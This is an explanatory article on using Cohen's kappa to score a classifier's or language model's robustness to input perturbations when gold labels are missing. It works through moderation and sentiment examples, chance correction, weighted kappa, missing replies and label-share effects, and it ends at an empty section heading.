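# Cohen's kappa as a measure of robustness when test labels are missing

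## Testing robustness when the correct answers are missing

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that measures how closely two sets of labels for the same items agree, beyond the agreement expected by chance. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced it in 1960 to compare two human judges. Machine-learning researchers have since used it to measure robustness, which here means that a model's predictions stay the same when its inputs are altered slightly. They run the model on the original and altered inputs, then use kappa to score how well the two sets of predictions match. This calculation doesn't require the correct answers.

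The models here are classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list. For example, a news site might use one to label each comment "keep" or "remove". The site has 1,000 recent comments that nobody has checked by hand. Its staff run the classifier on the original comments, and it labels 100 of them "remove". Then they swap two neighbouring letters somewhere in each comment, so that "people" becomes "poeple", and run the classifier again. It now labels 90 "remove". Across the two runs, 65 comments are labelled "remove" both times, 875 are labelled "keep" both times, and 60 change label.

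The typo is a perturbation, a small change to the input or the prompt that comes with it. The two lists are paired predictions because each comment has one entry in each. A comment whose label changed is a flip. The flip rate here is 6%, and the raw agreement, the share of comments with the same label in both lists, is 94%.

Most robustness tests instead report the drop in accuracy, which is the share of correct predictions on the clean inputs minus the share on the perturbed ones. Calculating it requires a gold label, the answer accepted as correct, for every comment. Without gold labels, nobody can tell whether the 60 flips caused by the typos turned correct predictions into errors, errors into correct predictions, or some of each.

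Paired predictions are useful even when accuracy can be measured, because they can reveal problems that accuracy hides. *The ICL Consistency Test* (Weber, Bruni and Hupkes, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that has the same accuracy under two equivalent wordings of an instruction but gets different items right each time. Someone looking only at accuracy would conclude that the model needs to get better at the task, when much of the problem is that its predictions depend on irrelevant wording. Comparing the predictions item by item reveals this dependence and doesn't require gold labels.

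### Where labels are missing

Some benchmarks publish their test inputs but keep the answers on a private server so that nobody can train on them. Developers can perturb the inputs as often as they like, but to get a score they have to submit their predictions to the server. These servers usually limit submissions, which makes it hard to score a model on the many perturbations that a thorough robustness test requires.

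Data from deployed systems lack labels because nobody has written any. Thousands of comments arrive every day, and paying people to judge them all would defeat the purpose of the model. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial sentiment classifiers, which label a text as positive, negative or neutral, on data that included unlabelled tweets about airlines.

Correct answers are also often missing when language models annotate text. A political scientist who once hired students to sort tweets by party can now prompt a language model to do it, with no training data. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2025) observe in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* that many researchers now use models this way without any validation data. The missing labels are what the researcher wants the model to produce, and there would be little reason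 to run it if reliable human codes already existed for the whole collection.

### The assumption that replaces the labels

Without gold labels, a tester can still rely on an assumption about how predictions should relate to each other. This assumption, called invariance, is that a label-preserving perturbation, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, should also leave the prediction unchanged. For example, a tester can tell that misspelling "people" as "poeple" doesn't affect whether a comment should be removed, even without knowing whether it should be.

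Software engineers used this idea before it was applied to language models. They call it metamorphic testing, and they use it when they don't know what a program's correct output is. For example, a programmer may have no independent way to check a routine's value for the sine of 1.3. But the sine of x always equals the sine of π − x, so the programmer can run the routine on both 1.3 and π − 1.3 and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the programmer has found a bug without knowing the true value.

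Ribeiro and colleagues applied this idea to language processing in CheckList, a method and software tool for testing language models behaviour by behaviour. They say metamorphic tests inspired two of its test types. In an invariance test, the tester applies a label-preserving perturbation and counts any change in the prediction as a failure. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes an edit that should move the prediction in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet aimed at an airline should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. Both tests work on unlabelled data. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025), which adapts CheckList's perturbations to large language models, explains that this is possible because the method checks whether a pair of outputs satisfies the expected relation, not whether either output is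 correct.

Kappa is suitable only for invariance tests, because it rises when predictions before and after a change match, and in some directional tests a match is a failure. In one CheckList test, the tester takes two questions that may or may not be duplicates and changes the country in only one of them, so that one is about England and the other about Turkey. The model should then label the pair "not duplicates", whatever it predicted before.

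For invariance tests, CheckList reports the failure rate, which is the same as the flip rate. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped one character with its neighbour in tweets, the rate ranged from 3.8% to 10.4% across five sentiment models from 2019 and 2020, three of them commercial services. Replacing one place name with another caused more failures in most of the models, and Google's service failed on 20.8% of those tweets. These models are old, but the exact rates matter less than the fact that measuring them required no gold labels.

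This approach works only if the perturbation preserves the correct label, which must be checked. Swapping a letter can turn an insult into a harmless word, and a moderation model that then changes its prediction is not making an error.

### Why counting matches is not enough

Under the invariance assumption, raw agreement is the obvious measure of robustness. The moderation model scored 94%, which seems good.

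Now suppose the owners replace the model with a program that labels every comment "keep". Typos never change its labels, so its raw agreement is 100%, higher than the real model's. By raw agreement alone, no moderator could be more robust, even though this program never removes a comment.

The same problem affects models that are nearly constant. The real model labels about nine comments in ten "keep" in both runs. If we randomly shuffled its second list of predictions among the 1,000 comments, the predictions would no longer depend on the text, but about 828 would still match the first list because "keep" is so common in both. Most of the model's 94% agreement would therefore be expected by chance.

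Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, illustrates this with invented observers. Observer A says "No" to 80 out of 100 subjects. Observer B agrees with A on 80 of the subjects. Observer C says "No" to everybody and so also agrees with A on 80, although C's answers carry no information about the subjects. Kappa is 0.37 for A and B but zero for A and C.

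Raw agreement also depends on how many labels there are to choose from. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two people who label at random, using each category equally often. They will match on half the items if there are two categories and on a third if there are three, so 70% agreement is further above chance with three labels than with two. When the categories are very unequal in size, even high raw agreement can be no better than chance. If both people put 95% of items in the same one of two categories, they should match on 90.5% by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than guessing.

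This is why people use a chance-corrected coefficient. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the raw agreement, then divides by the largest value that difference could have. Kappa is undefined for the constant moderator, because when every label in both lists is the same, chance agreement is 100% and the divisor is zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns readers about this case, since it is easy to mistake unanimous labels for a perfect score. Bland's observer C gets a kappa of zero rather than an undefined one because observer A used both labels.

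Weber and colleagues used kappa to compare a model's predictions before and after irrelevant changes to its prompt. Before interpreting their scores, they checked whether the consistency they measured came from models predicting a single label over and over, and found that it did not. This check is sensible and only requires looking at the label shares, the fraction of items that received each label.

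### From two judges to two runs

Cohen did not have robustness testing in mind when he proposed kappa in 1960. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (Silveira and Siqueira, 2022) describes the first example in his paper, in which two clinical psychologists diagnose people as schizophrenic, neurotic or brain-damaged. The table compares one psychologist's diagnoses with the other's and does not include true diagnoses.

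Researchers at the time commonly analyzed such a table using raw agreement or the chi-squared test, and neither worked well. The chi-squared test detects any departure from chance, so it gives a high value both to judges who agree and to judges who systematically contradict each other. Cohen's first table shows how misleading this can be. Cohen computed chi-squared for it, found a significant association, and argued that association was not the same as agreement. Silveira and Siqueira later calculated kappa for that table, which Cohen had not done, and got −0.092, meaning that the two psychologists had agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

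Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, attribute to Cohen a set-up in which two raters each put the same subjects into one of several categories. The categories cover every case, do not overlap, and have no order. The raters work independently and need not use the categories equally often. Nearly all of this still applies when the moderation model's first and second runs replace the two raters. Independence is harder to assume, because the same model produced both lists and any quirks it has affect both.

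Bland's textbook contains a closer precedent. Researchers asked 94 schoolchildren in Derbyshire whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once in a questionnaire and once in an interview, and 86 of them gave the same answer both times. Each child gave both answers, and only the way of asking changed, much as when a tester rewords a prompt. The researchers could compare the answers without knowing which children had smoked.

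### Reliability and validity

It also provides none. Children who had smoked and denied it twice would count as agreeing, just like children who told the truth twice.

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, use "validity" to mean agreement between a rater and a gold standard, and "reliability" to mean agreement between two raters when no gold standard exists. Kappa can measure either, depending on which sets of ratings are compared. It measures reliability when it compares a model's original and perturbed predictions.

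Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity, because if annotators contradict each other, either some of them are wrong or the categories do not suit the data. But good agreement does not guarantee validity, since two annotators can share a prejudice and both be wrong. This is a greater concern for two runs of one model, because we should expect them to share biases.

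In the CheckList tests, Microsoft's sentiment service was among the steadier ones under typos, which changed its prediction on 5.6% of tweets. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested it on simple sentences with known answers. It misclassified every sentence of the type "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", which should be rated positive or neutral. The two tests used different texts, so they do not show how typos affect that error, but they do show that a low flip rate is little evidence that a model handles negation correctly.

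### Checking stability before paying for labels

Agreement cannot establish that a model is right, but Barrie and colleagues give a practical reason for measuring it before the labels arrive. Their reason concerns the order in which a researcher spends money.

Prompt stability is the consistency of a model's classifications when the same prompt is run repeatedly or reworded without changing its meaning. It can be measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. Suppose a researcher wants to sort tweets into populist and not populist. Coding a large sample by hand to check the model's accuracy is slow and expensive, so the researcher can first run the model with a few paraphrased prompts, which is cheap. If the labels change a great deal between paraphrases, the prompt may be ambiguous, the texts may not contain the needed information, or "populist" may be too vague a category to code.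 Any of these problems could lead the researcher to redefine the task, and any hand coding already done under the old definition would then be partly wasted.

This approach does save money. Barrie and colleagues used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already dated when they published, to classify about 3.1 million rows across twelve tasks for roughly $158. They found that a 2% subsample, costing about $3, was enough to recover the basic pattern for most tasks.

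In most of the paper, they are careful about what stability implies about accuracy. They write that high stability could mean that a model is consistently right or consistently wrong, while low stability is a good indication that accuracy will also be low. But one of their tables lists high stability as suggesting that "the construct being measured is valid". In the text they call this indication "in no way definitive", and the table is too generous for the reason Artstein and Poesio give.

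They also assume that the labels will come eventually, and they expect researchers who pass the stability check to then test accuracy in the usual way. A political scientist with a sample of tweets can do that. The owners of the moderation model may never label more than a small fraction of the comments it processes, and for the rest, agreement between runs will be their only measurement.

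## How kappa is computed from two sets of predictions

To compute kappa, the site's staff run the model on the original and the perturbed comments with the same settings, saving each prediction under its comment's ID. Then they match the two lists by ID and count how many comments received each combination of labels.

Matching by ID matters because software that processes comments in parallel may return them in a different order each time. If the staff compared the two lists line by line, they could pair predictions for unrelated comments without noticing, and kappa would then be near zero however robust the model is.

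### A table with two labels

The typos in the earlier example reduced the number of "remove" labels from 100 to 90. The arithmetic is easier to follow when that number stays the same, so suppose the staff try another perturbation, such as deleting the full stop at the end of each comment. The model labels 100 of the 1,000 comments "remove" both before and after the deletion, but 20 comments lose that label and 20 others gain it.

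| | Perturbed: remove | Perturbed: keep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: remove** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Original: keep** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement, written P_o, comes from the diagonal, where the two labels match. It is (80 + 880) / 1,000 = 0.96.

Chance agreement, P_e, depends only on how often each label appears in each set of predictions. The second run flagged 10% of the comments. If it had chosen them at random, it would have flagged about 10 of the 100 comments that the first run flagged and left about 810 of the other 900 unflagged. That makes 820 matches out of 1,000, so P_e = 0.82. In general, P_e is found by multiplying each label's share in the first set by its share in the second, then adding the products. Here that is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82.

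Kappa, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most there could have been:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.14 / 0.18 = 0.78

The formula can also be written as κ = 1 − (1 − P_o) / (1 − P_e), which is often easier to think about. The fraction is the number of flips that happened divided by the number expected by chance. Here, 40 comments flipped and 180 flips were expected by chance, so κ = 1 − 40/180 = 0.78. The typos caused 60 flips, compared with 172 expected by chance, so κ = 1 − 60/172 = 0.65.

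A worked example in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* has the same label shares but more disagreement. Two graders each pass 90 of 100 items and disagree on 10. Chance agreement is again 0.82, but raw agreement is 0.90 and κ is only 0.44. With these label shares, each extra percentage point of disagreement lowers κ by about 0.056, so a six-point gap in raw agreement produces a gap of 0.33 in κ.

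No gold label enters this calculation at any step, so κ would still be 0.78 even if the model were wrong about every comment.

The *cohen_kappa_score* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, takes the two lists of predictions and returns κ. The order of the lists doesn't matter, because swapping them swaps the rows and columns of the table and leaves both the diagonal and the products unchanged. Computing kappa therefore doesn't require assuming that the original run is correct.

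### A table with three labels

The procedure is the same for any number of labels. Suppose a sentiment classifier labels 200 reviews, and then labels them again after a tester has paraphrased each one:

| | Perturbed: negative | Perturbed: neutral | Perturbed: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original: negative** | 70 | 6 | 4 | 80 |
| **Original: neutral** | 8 | 40 | 12 | 60 |
| **Original: positive** | 2 | 4 | 54 | 60 |
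| **Total** | 80 | 50 | 70 | 200 |

The diagonal adds up to 164, so P_o = 164/200 = 0.82. The label shares are 40%, 30% and 30% in the original run and 40%, 25% and 35% in the perturbed one. Multiplying each label's two shares and adding the products gives P_e = 0.16 + 0.075 + 0.105 = 0.34, so κ = 0.48 / 0.66 = 0.73.

Raw agreement is 82% for the reviews and 96% for the comments, but the two values of κ are close. The review labels are more evenly spread, so we would expect far fewer matches by chance.

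The table is worth keeping because it shows the direction of the changes, which κ does not. Twelve reviews moved from neutral to positive and only four moved the other way, which suggests that paraphrasing made the reviews read as more favourable.

### Undefined, zero and negative values

For the program that labels every comment "keep", P_o and P_e are both 1, so the formula gives 0/0. This happens only when every prediction in both sets is the same label, because otherwise chance agreement, P_e, is less than 1.

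In this case, scikit-learn issues a warning and returns "nan" ("not a number"). scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026) introduced an option, replace_undefined_by, that lets the user choose a number between −1 and 1 to return instead. This is convenient for automated reports, but no choice is really right. Returning 1 would give a perfect robustness score to the program that keeps every comment, while returning 0 would suggest that its predictions matched only as often as expected by chance. It's better to leave the value undefined and report that the model used only one label.

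If only one of the runs is constant, κ is 0, whatever the raw agreement. Suppose the model labels every perturbed comment "keep". A comment then matches only if its original label was also "keep", so P_o equals the original share of "keep". Chance agreement is that share times 1, plus the original share of "remove" times 0, which is the same number. The numerator of κ is therefore zero, while the denominator is not, because the original run used "remove" at least once. The same argument works for any number of labels.

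κ can therefore be the same in very different situations. If the model flagged none of the perturbed comments, κ is zero whether the model flagged 20 of the 1,000 original comments (98% raw agreement) or 500 (50%).

Both special cases appear in a single set of human ratings. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) altered moral dilemmas from an internet forum to see whether models would change their verdicts. Two reviewers checked 100 of the altered texts. When asked whether the alteration had changed the feature it was meant to change, one reviewer answered yes for all 100 and the other for 98. They agreed on 98% of the texts, but κ was 0.00. It was zero because one reviewer never answered no, so it does not show that they were guessing. When asked whether the core conflict had survived, both reviewers answered yes every time, and the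 entry for κ is blank.

Kappa is negative when the two runs match less often than chance would produce. It reaches −1 only if there are two labels, each run uses both equally often, and every item flips. With 100 flags in each run of the moderation model, κ is lowest when no comment is flagged in both runs. There are then 200 flips, compared with the 180 expected by chance, so κ is −0.11.

### Replies without a usable label

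A language model sometimes refuses to answer or writes something that doesn't match any label. How the tester handles these replies can change κ a lot.

One option is to drop the item from both lists. Weber and colleagues masked every prediction that fell outside the task's label set. In *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema*, Murin (2026) had two OpenAI models fill in a form for each hospital discharge summary in a set, using three differently worded prompts, and excluded any form that an automatic check found malformed.

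The alternative is to count "no usable label" as a separate label. Suppose that in the moderation case, 50 of the 880 comments that were "keep" in both runs instead get an unusable reply in the perturbed run. If the staff drop those 50, κ is still 0.78. If they count them as a third label, the 50 comments become flips and κ falls to 0.60. If the same 50 comments instead get unusable replies in both runs, dropping them still gives 0.78, but counting them adds 50 matches on a rare label and raises κ to 0.85, so the model gets a higher robustness score for consistently failing to answer.

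Statisticians have studied a similar problem with human raters who skip items. In *Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data*, de Raadt, Warrens and colleagues (2019) found that treating missing ratings as a regular category made κ heavily biased in many of their simulations. They recommend dropping the incomplete items if the ratings are missing completely at random or "not at random" (the chance that a rating is missing depends on its value).

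Their advice works for a crashed server or a garbled reply, where the model would presumably have given a label if nothing had gone wrong. It works less well for refusals, because a refusal may be the model's actual response to the input. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the instructions and gave the models only the dilemma, 21.0% of the replies contained no verdict, compared with 2.0% when they moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model's task. They counted "No Verdict" as a fifth category, which was sensible because dropping those replies would have hidden one of the largest effects of the change. Whichever option testers choose, they should report how many unusable replies each run produced.

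Testers can also leave items out to make κ depend less on accuracy. *Mind the instructions* (2023) does this by computing κ only on items that the model got right in at least one of the two runs. This requires gold labels, so it isn't possible when test labels are missing. With two labels, any item whose prediction changed between runs was right once and stays in, while items that were wrong both times are dropped even though their predictions matched. Raw agreement can therefore only fall, and a κ computed this way shouldn't be compared with one computed on all the items.

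### Ordered labels and merged labels

Ordinary κ treats all flips alike, but a prediction that goes from negative to positive has changed more than one that goes from negative to neutral. Weighted κ accounts for this by giving partial credit when the two predictions are close.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GenPT*, used linearly weighted kappa to compare predictions before and after a perturbation. They had language models play characters and answer psychological questionnaires, first without any special setting and then as if in a job interview or a confidential counselling session. With K ordered labels, a pair of predictions d steps apart gets a credit of 1 − d/(K − 1), so an exact match gets 1 and a pair at opposite ends of the scale gets 0. The tester averages these credits to get the observed agreement, does the same for the pairs expected by chance, and puts both numbers into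 the usual formula. With two labels, every credit is either 1 or 0, so the result is ordinary κ.

Weighted κ here counts a one-step flip as half an agreement. The 200 reviews include 164 exact matches, 30 one-step flips and 6 two-step flips, so the observed agreement is (164 + 15) / 200 = 0.895. By chance, 34% of the reviews would match exactly and 40% would differ by one step, so the expected agreement is 0.34 + 0.20 = 0.54. Weighted κ is then (0.895 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.77, compared with 0.73 without weights.

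Another common scheme squares the distance, so the credit is 1 − (d/(K − 1))². A one-step disagreement on a three-label scale now gets a credit of 0.75, and κ for the reviews rises to 0.81, even though the model's predictions are the same in all three calculations.

The difference can be larger in small samples. In *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), two people rated seven proposed ways of governing AI on a four-point scale of readiness. They gave the same rating to five and were one point apart on the other two. Kappa was 0.74 with squared-distance weights and 0.53 without weights. Ansari had specified the squared version in advance and reported both values, which is good practice because an author could otherwise try all the schemes and publish the most flattering result.

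The weights depend on how far a prediction moved, but not on its direction. In the questionnaire answers Wang and colleagues collected, those about suicidal thoughts had a weighted κ of 0.79 between the neutral and counselling conditions, which looks fairly stable. Few of these answers changed, but 88% of those that did moved towards fewer suicidal thoughts.

Weights make sense only if the labels have an order. The fields Murin studied could be "yes", "no" or "not documented", where the last means that the doctor's note never mentions the matter. Murin used ordinary κ because "not documented" isn't a midpoint between "yes" and "no". As a separate check, Murin merged "no" and "not documented" into one label and recomputed the scores, and most of the disagreement between prompts disappeared.

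Merging two labels never lowers raw agreement, because predictions that matched before still match. Kappa can rise or fall, since chance agreement usually rises too. If the tester merges "neutral" and "positive" in the review table, raw agreement rises from 0.82 to 0.90 and κ from 0.73 to 0.79. If the tester instead merges "negative" and "positive", to separate reviews that express an opinion from those that don't, raw agreement still rises, to 0.85, but κ falls to 0.625. So a κ for three labels is not interchangeable with a κ for two, even when both come from the same predictions.

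### Several perturbations

Cohen's kappa compares two sets of predictions, but a robustness test usually involves more than one perturbation. The simplest solution is to compute κ between the original run and each perturbed run, then take the average. Weber and colleagues compute a κ for each feature of the prompt that they vary, such as the number of solved examples, then average these into one score per model. An average of 0.70 could mean that κ was 0.70 for every perturbation, or that it was 0.90 for two and 0.30 for a third. Anyone about to deploy the model would want to know about the low value, so a report should give the separate values alongside the average. Pooling all the prediction pairs into one table instead of averaging can give a different value if the label shares differ between perturbations.

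Murin used three prompts of equal standing, none of them the original, and so computed κ for each of the three possible pairs. The form had 17 yes/no/not-documented fields, which gave 51 values for each model. Before taking the median, Murin removed any field with fewer than ten "yes" answers across all the prompts, because κ is unreliable when a label is that rare. In the comparison of the two models, this removed one field and left 48 values.

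To compare the models, Murin subtracted one model's κ from the other's for each field and pair of prompts, took the median of the three differences in each field, and then took the median across fields. Subtracting one model's overall median from the other's would have been simpler, but the two medians may come from different fields, so their difference might not describe the change in any actual field.

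If kappa is undefined ("nan") for one perturbation, an ordinary average of all the values will also be "nan". The tester can reasonably skip that value if they report doing so. Replacing it with 1 would raise the average whenever the model predicted a single label throughout.

Another option is to combine the predictions instead of the scores. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) takes the majority vote of a model's predictions across paraphrases of a question, then counts how often the vote differs from the prediction for the original wording. This can give a very different result from averaging the scores. Suppose the staff paraphrase every comment in five ways, each set of paraphrases produces the same table as the deleted full stops did, and no comment's label changes in more than one set. Each κ is 0.78, and so is their average. But at least four of the five paraphrases of every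 comment get the original label, so the vote always matches the original prediction. Its κ is therefore 1, even though 200 of the 1,000 comments received two different labels across their paraphrases.

The relevant number depends on how the site will use the model. If it plans to paraphrase each new comment five times and take a vote, it can use the κ of the vote. If it will run the model once on each comment as typed, the average of 0.78 is more relevant.

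## What the correction for chance assumes

When the site's staff subtract chance agreement, they compare their model with an imaginary one that also flags 100 comments in each run but picks the second 100 at random. The imaginary model's κ would average about 0.

With two labels, κ = 0 therefore means that the perturbed predictions keep their label shares but carry no information about the original ones. In that case, a comment would have a 10% chance of being flagged in the perturbed run whether or not the original run had flagged it. After the staff deleted the full stops, the real model flagged 80% of the comments it had flagged before and 2.2% of the others.

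*Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (2025) compares chance in Cohen's kappa to each observer tossing an unfair coin, weighted to match that observer's label shares. Other definitions of chance use differently weighted coins and give other coefficients.

With three or more labels, κ can be 0 even when the two runs are closely related. Suppose a sentiment classifier predicts "negative", "neutral" and "positive" equally often, and a perturbation leaves every "negative" unchanged but swaps "neutral" and "positive". A third of the predictions match, which is what chance would produce, so κ is 0. The original label still determines the perturbed one exactly, but κ doesn't reflect this because it counts only matches.

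### The copy model

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) proposes a model that gives κ values between 0 and 1 a simple interpretation. The paper studies how similarly image classifiers and people behave by applying κ to whether both got the same images right, which requires gold labels. But its results hold for κ between any two lists of labels.

Imagine that the perturbed run carries each original prediction over with probability c, the copy probability. Otherwise it draws a new label at random, using the same label shares as the original run. Every copied prediction matches the original, and a redrawn one matches with probability P_e, so the expected raw agreement is

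P_o = c + (1 − c) × P_e

Subtracting P_e from both sides gives P_o − P_e = c × (1 − P_e). Dividing by 1 − P_e then gives κ = c.

In the moderation case κ is 0.78, so the model would be copying its original labels for 78% of the comments and redrawing labels for the other 22%, about 222 comments. A redrawn label differs from the original 18% of the time, which gives the 40 observed flips. The other 182 redraws produce the label the comment already had, usually "keep", so they don't count as flips. κ can therefore be well below 1 even though only 4% of labels flip.

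### Borderline items

A common objection to this kind of correction is that real judges don't choose labels at random. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (2022) compared the chance agreement that several coefficients estimate with the chance agreement observed among raters. Kappa's estimates explained about 15% of the variance in observed chance agreement, and they tended to be higher where it was lower.

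The objection is even more obvious for two runs of one model, since nobody would expect their predictions to be unrelated. The model may not be guessing, either. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers for *Same Text, Different Prediction* and found that running the same input again under identical conditions gave exactly the same scores.

This doesn't make κ invalid, because P_e can serve as a reference point without describing how the model works. But two runs of one model should easily agree more often than P_e, so a κ somewhat above 0 is only weak evidence of robustness.

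The copy model is easier to refute because it has a specific implication for which items flip. In the moderation case, every flagged comment would have the same 20% chance of losing its flag, which seems unlikely when some are blatant threats and others are mildly rude jokes.

There is a mathematical reason to expect borderline comments to flip more often. A classifier typically computes a score for each label, called a logit, and picks the label with the highest one. The margin is the gap between the top two logits. For the prediction to flip, another label has to catch up with the winner, so the two logits must together move by at least the margin. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use this to prove that a flip is possible only if

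margin ≤ √2 × displacement

where the displacement is the square root of the summed squared changes in the logits. If a typo causes a displacement of 1, a comment with a margin of 2 can't flip, while one with a margin of 0.1 might.

This inequality alone doesn't show that flips are concentrated on borderline items, since a perturbation could move the logits of confident predictions further. But experiments do find this concentration. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typos, then gave them to six open-weight models. For each model, they sorted the questions it had originally answered correctly into four groups by the gap between the probabilities of its top two answers. In all six models, answers became wrong most often in the group with the smallest gaps and much less often in the groups with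 wider gaps.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, found the same pattern when they added an unrelated sentence to yes/no questions about images. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) used paraphrased questions about medical images and measured the model's uncertainty by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over several answers. When a question whose answer flipped was compared with one whose answer didn't, the flipped one had the higher entropy about 82% of the time.

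A wide margin gives some protection against a perturbation, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer won't flip. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) also found higher average uncertainty among answers that flipped, but the difference wasn't strong or consistent enough to predict individual flips. Its perturbations added "none of the above" to the answer options, which changes a question more than a typo does. Kasa and colleagues found that small changes in numerical rounding flipped only near-ties. But in some models, adding filler to the start of a text changed the position assigned to every word, and this flipped confident predictions too.

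The copy model is probably wrong about which items flip, but kappa doesn't depend on that model. A κ of 0.78 still means that the tested model produced 78% fewer flips than expected by chance.

The staff can't read the remaining 22% as the share of unreliable predictions. Suppose 80 comments are borderline, 40 of which the model originally flagged, and after any perturbation the model flags each of the 80 independently with probability 1/2. Its predictions for the other 920 never change. On average, 20 borderline comments lose their flag and 20 gain one, which gives the same table and the same κ as redrawing 222 comments.

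The staff could tell these two cases apart by trying more perturbations. If the model redrew the labels of a new random selection of comments each time, only about 33 of the 100 flagged comments would keep their flag through all five perturbations. If it decided the same 80 borderline comments by coin toss each time, about 61 would. This test doesn't require gold labels either.

### When the label shares change

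The result κ = c requires the label shares to stay the same, but a perturbation can change them. Klein and colleagues therefore derived a second formula, for the case where the redrawn labels come from different shares. If p is a label's share in the original predictions and q is its share in the perturbed ones, then

κ = c × (1 − Σp²) / (1 − Σpq)

where Σ means adding up over all the labels. The fraction is a mismatch factor, which is 1 if the label shares haven't changed. It can be above or below 1 otherwise, depending on which way they moved.

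Suppose three perturbations each flip 40 of the 1,000 comments, starting from 100 flags:

| Direction of the 40 flips | Flags afterwards | Flips expected by chance | Copy probability c | Mismatch factor | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All remove a flag | 60 | 148 | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.73 |
| 20 remove, 20 add | 100 | 180 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| All add a flag | 140 | 212 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

Raw agreement is 96% in every row. Kappa differs because removing flags makes the labels more uneven, so fewer flips are expected by chance. Adding flags has the opposite effect.

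The copy probability varies much more than κ does. To remove 40 of the 100 flags by redrawing labels as "keep", the perturbed run has to redraw 40% of all comments, most of which were already "keep". To add 40 flags by redrawing labels as "remove", it has to redraw only about 4%.

The copy probability c also depends on which run is treated as the source. In the top row, if the run with 60 flags is the source instead, c rises from 0.60 to 0.96 while κ stays at 0.73. The original run is the natural source when the tester made the perturbed texts from the original ones. But if the runs use several paraphrases of equal standing, none is the natural source, and c is hard to interpret.

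Klein and colleagues point out that the mismatch factor is always 1 if the source uses its labels equally often. The staff could arrange this without gold labels by picking 500 comments that the model originally flagged and 500 that it didn't. Forty flips would then give a κ of 0.92 regardless of their direction. But this κ would describe an artificially balanced sample rather than the comments the site normally receives.

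The direction of the flips affects κ more when there are many of them. Suppose a classifier labels 700 of 1,000 reviews positive and 300 negative, and a perturbation flips 400 of these labels. Raw agreement is 60% whichever labels flip, but κ is 0.05 if 200 flip each way and 0.31 if all 400 go from positive to negative.

Kappa is higher after the one-way flips, which is correct in the sense that those labels carry more information about the original ones. After the balanced flips, 71% of the originally positive reviews are labelled positive, but so are 67% of the originally negative ones, so the original label hardly affects the new one. After the one-way flips, 43% of the originally positive reviews are labelled positive, and none of the originally negative ones are.

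Shankar and Bangdiwala give a similar example with two human raters who agree on 60% of the items. Kappa is 0.13 when both raters say "yes" more often than "no", and 0.26 when one mostly says "yes" and the other mostly says "no". Feinstein and Cicchetti had earlier described this as a paradox, and Shankar and Bangdiwala call it the opposite of what is desired. Their complaint is reasonable for robustness testing. One-way flips would cut the share of positive reviews from 70% to 30%, while balanced flips would leave it at 70%. The one-way flips could matter more to the classifier's owner, yet they give a higher kappa.

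### The highest possible kappa

If the label shares change, some flips are unavoidable and κ can't reach 1. The two runs can agree on a label for at most the smaller of its two shares. Adding up these smaller shares gives the highest possible raw agreement, and putting that into the usual formula gives the highest possible kappa:

κ_max = (Σ min(p, q) − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

In the typo test, the number of flags fell from 100 to 90, so at least 10 comments must have changed labels. The highest κ possible with those totals, κ_max, is 0.94. The actual κ was 0.65, so the change in label shares explains little of the shortfall from 1.

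In a robustness test, dividing κ by κ_max hides the change in label shares that the perturbation caused, although it may seem fairer because every model could then score 1. Klein and colleagues discuss a related idea, Safak's 2020 proposal to rescale κ between its theoretical limits so that a difference in accuracy between two classifiers wouldn't affect the score. This can make sense for two separate classifiers whose difference in accuracy is already known, to find out whether they are otherwise similar.

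If a perturbation removes 40 of the 100 flags and adds none, κ and κ_max are both 0.73, so their ratio is 1. If it removes 20 flags and adds 20, the ratio is 0.78. A perturbation that removed 99 flags and added none would also get a ratio of 1, even though κ would be only 0.02.

One-way shifts this large do occur. Wang, Yao and colleagues tested Qwen2-VL-7B, an older open-weight model, on 2,374 yes/no questions about images from a benchmark called MME, introducing the unrelated sentence as a caption "possibly related to the image". The share of "yes" answers fell by 41.7 percentage points, from about 53% to 11%. Since 42.0% of the answers flipped, nearly all the flips went from "yes" to "no".

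These figures imply a κ of about 0.20, which correctly indicates poor stability. κ_max is also about 0.20, however, so the ratio of κ to κ_max is about 0.97. The sentence lowered the model's accuracy from 87.6% to 60.1%, but anyone who saw only the ratio would think it had barely affected the model.

### Testing for a one-way shift

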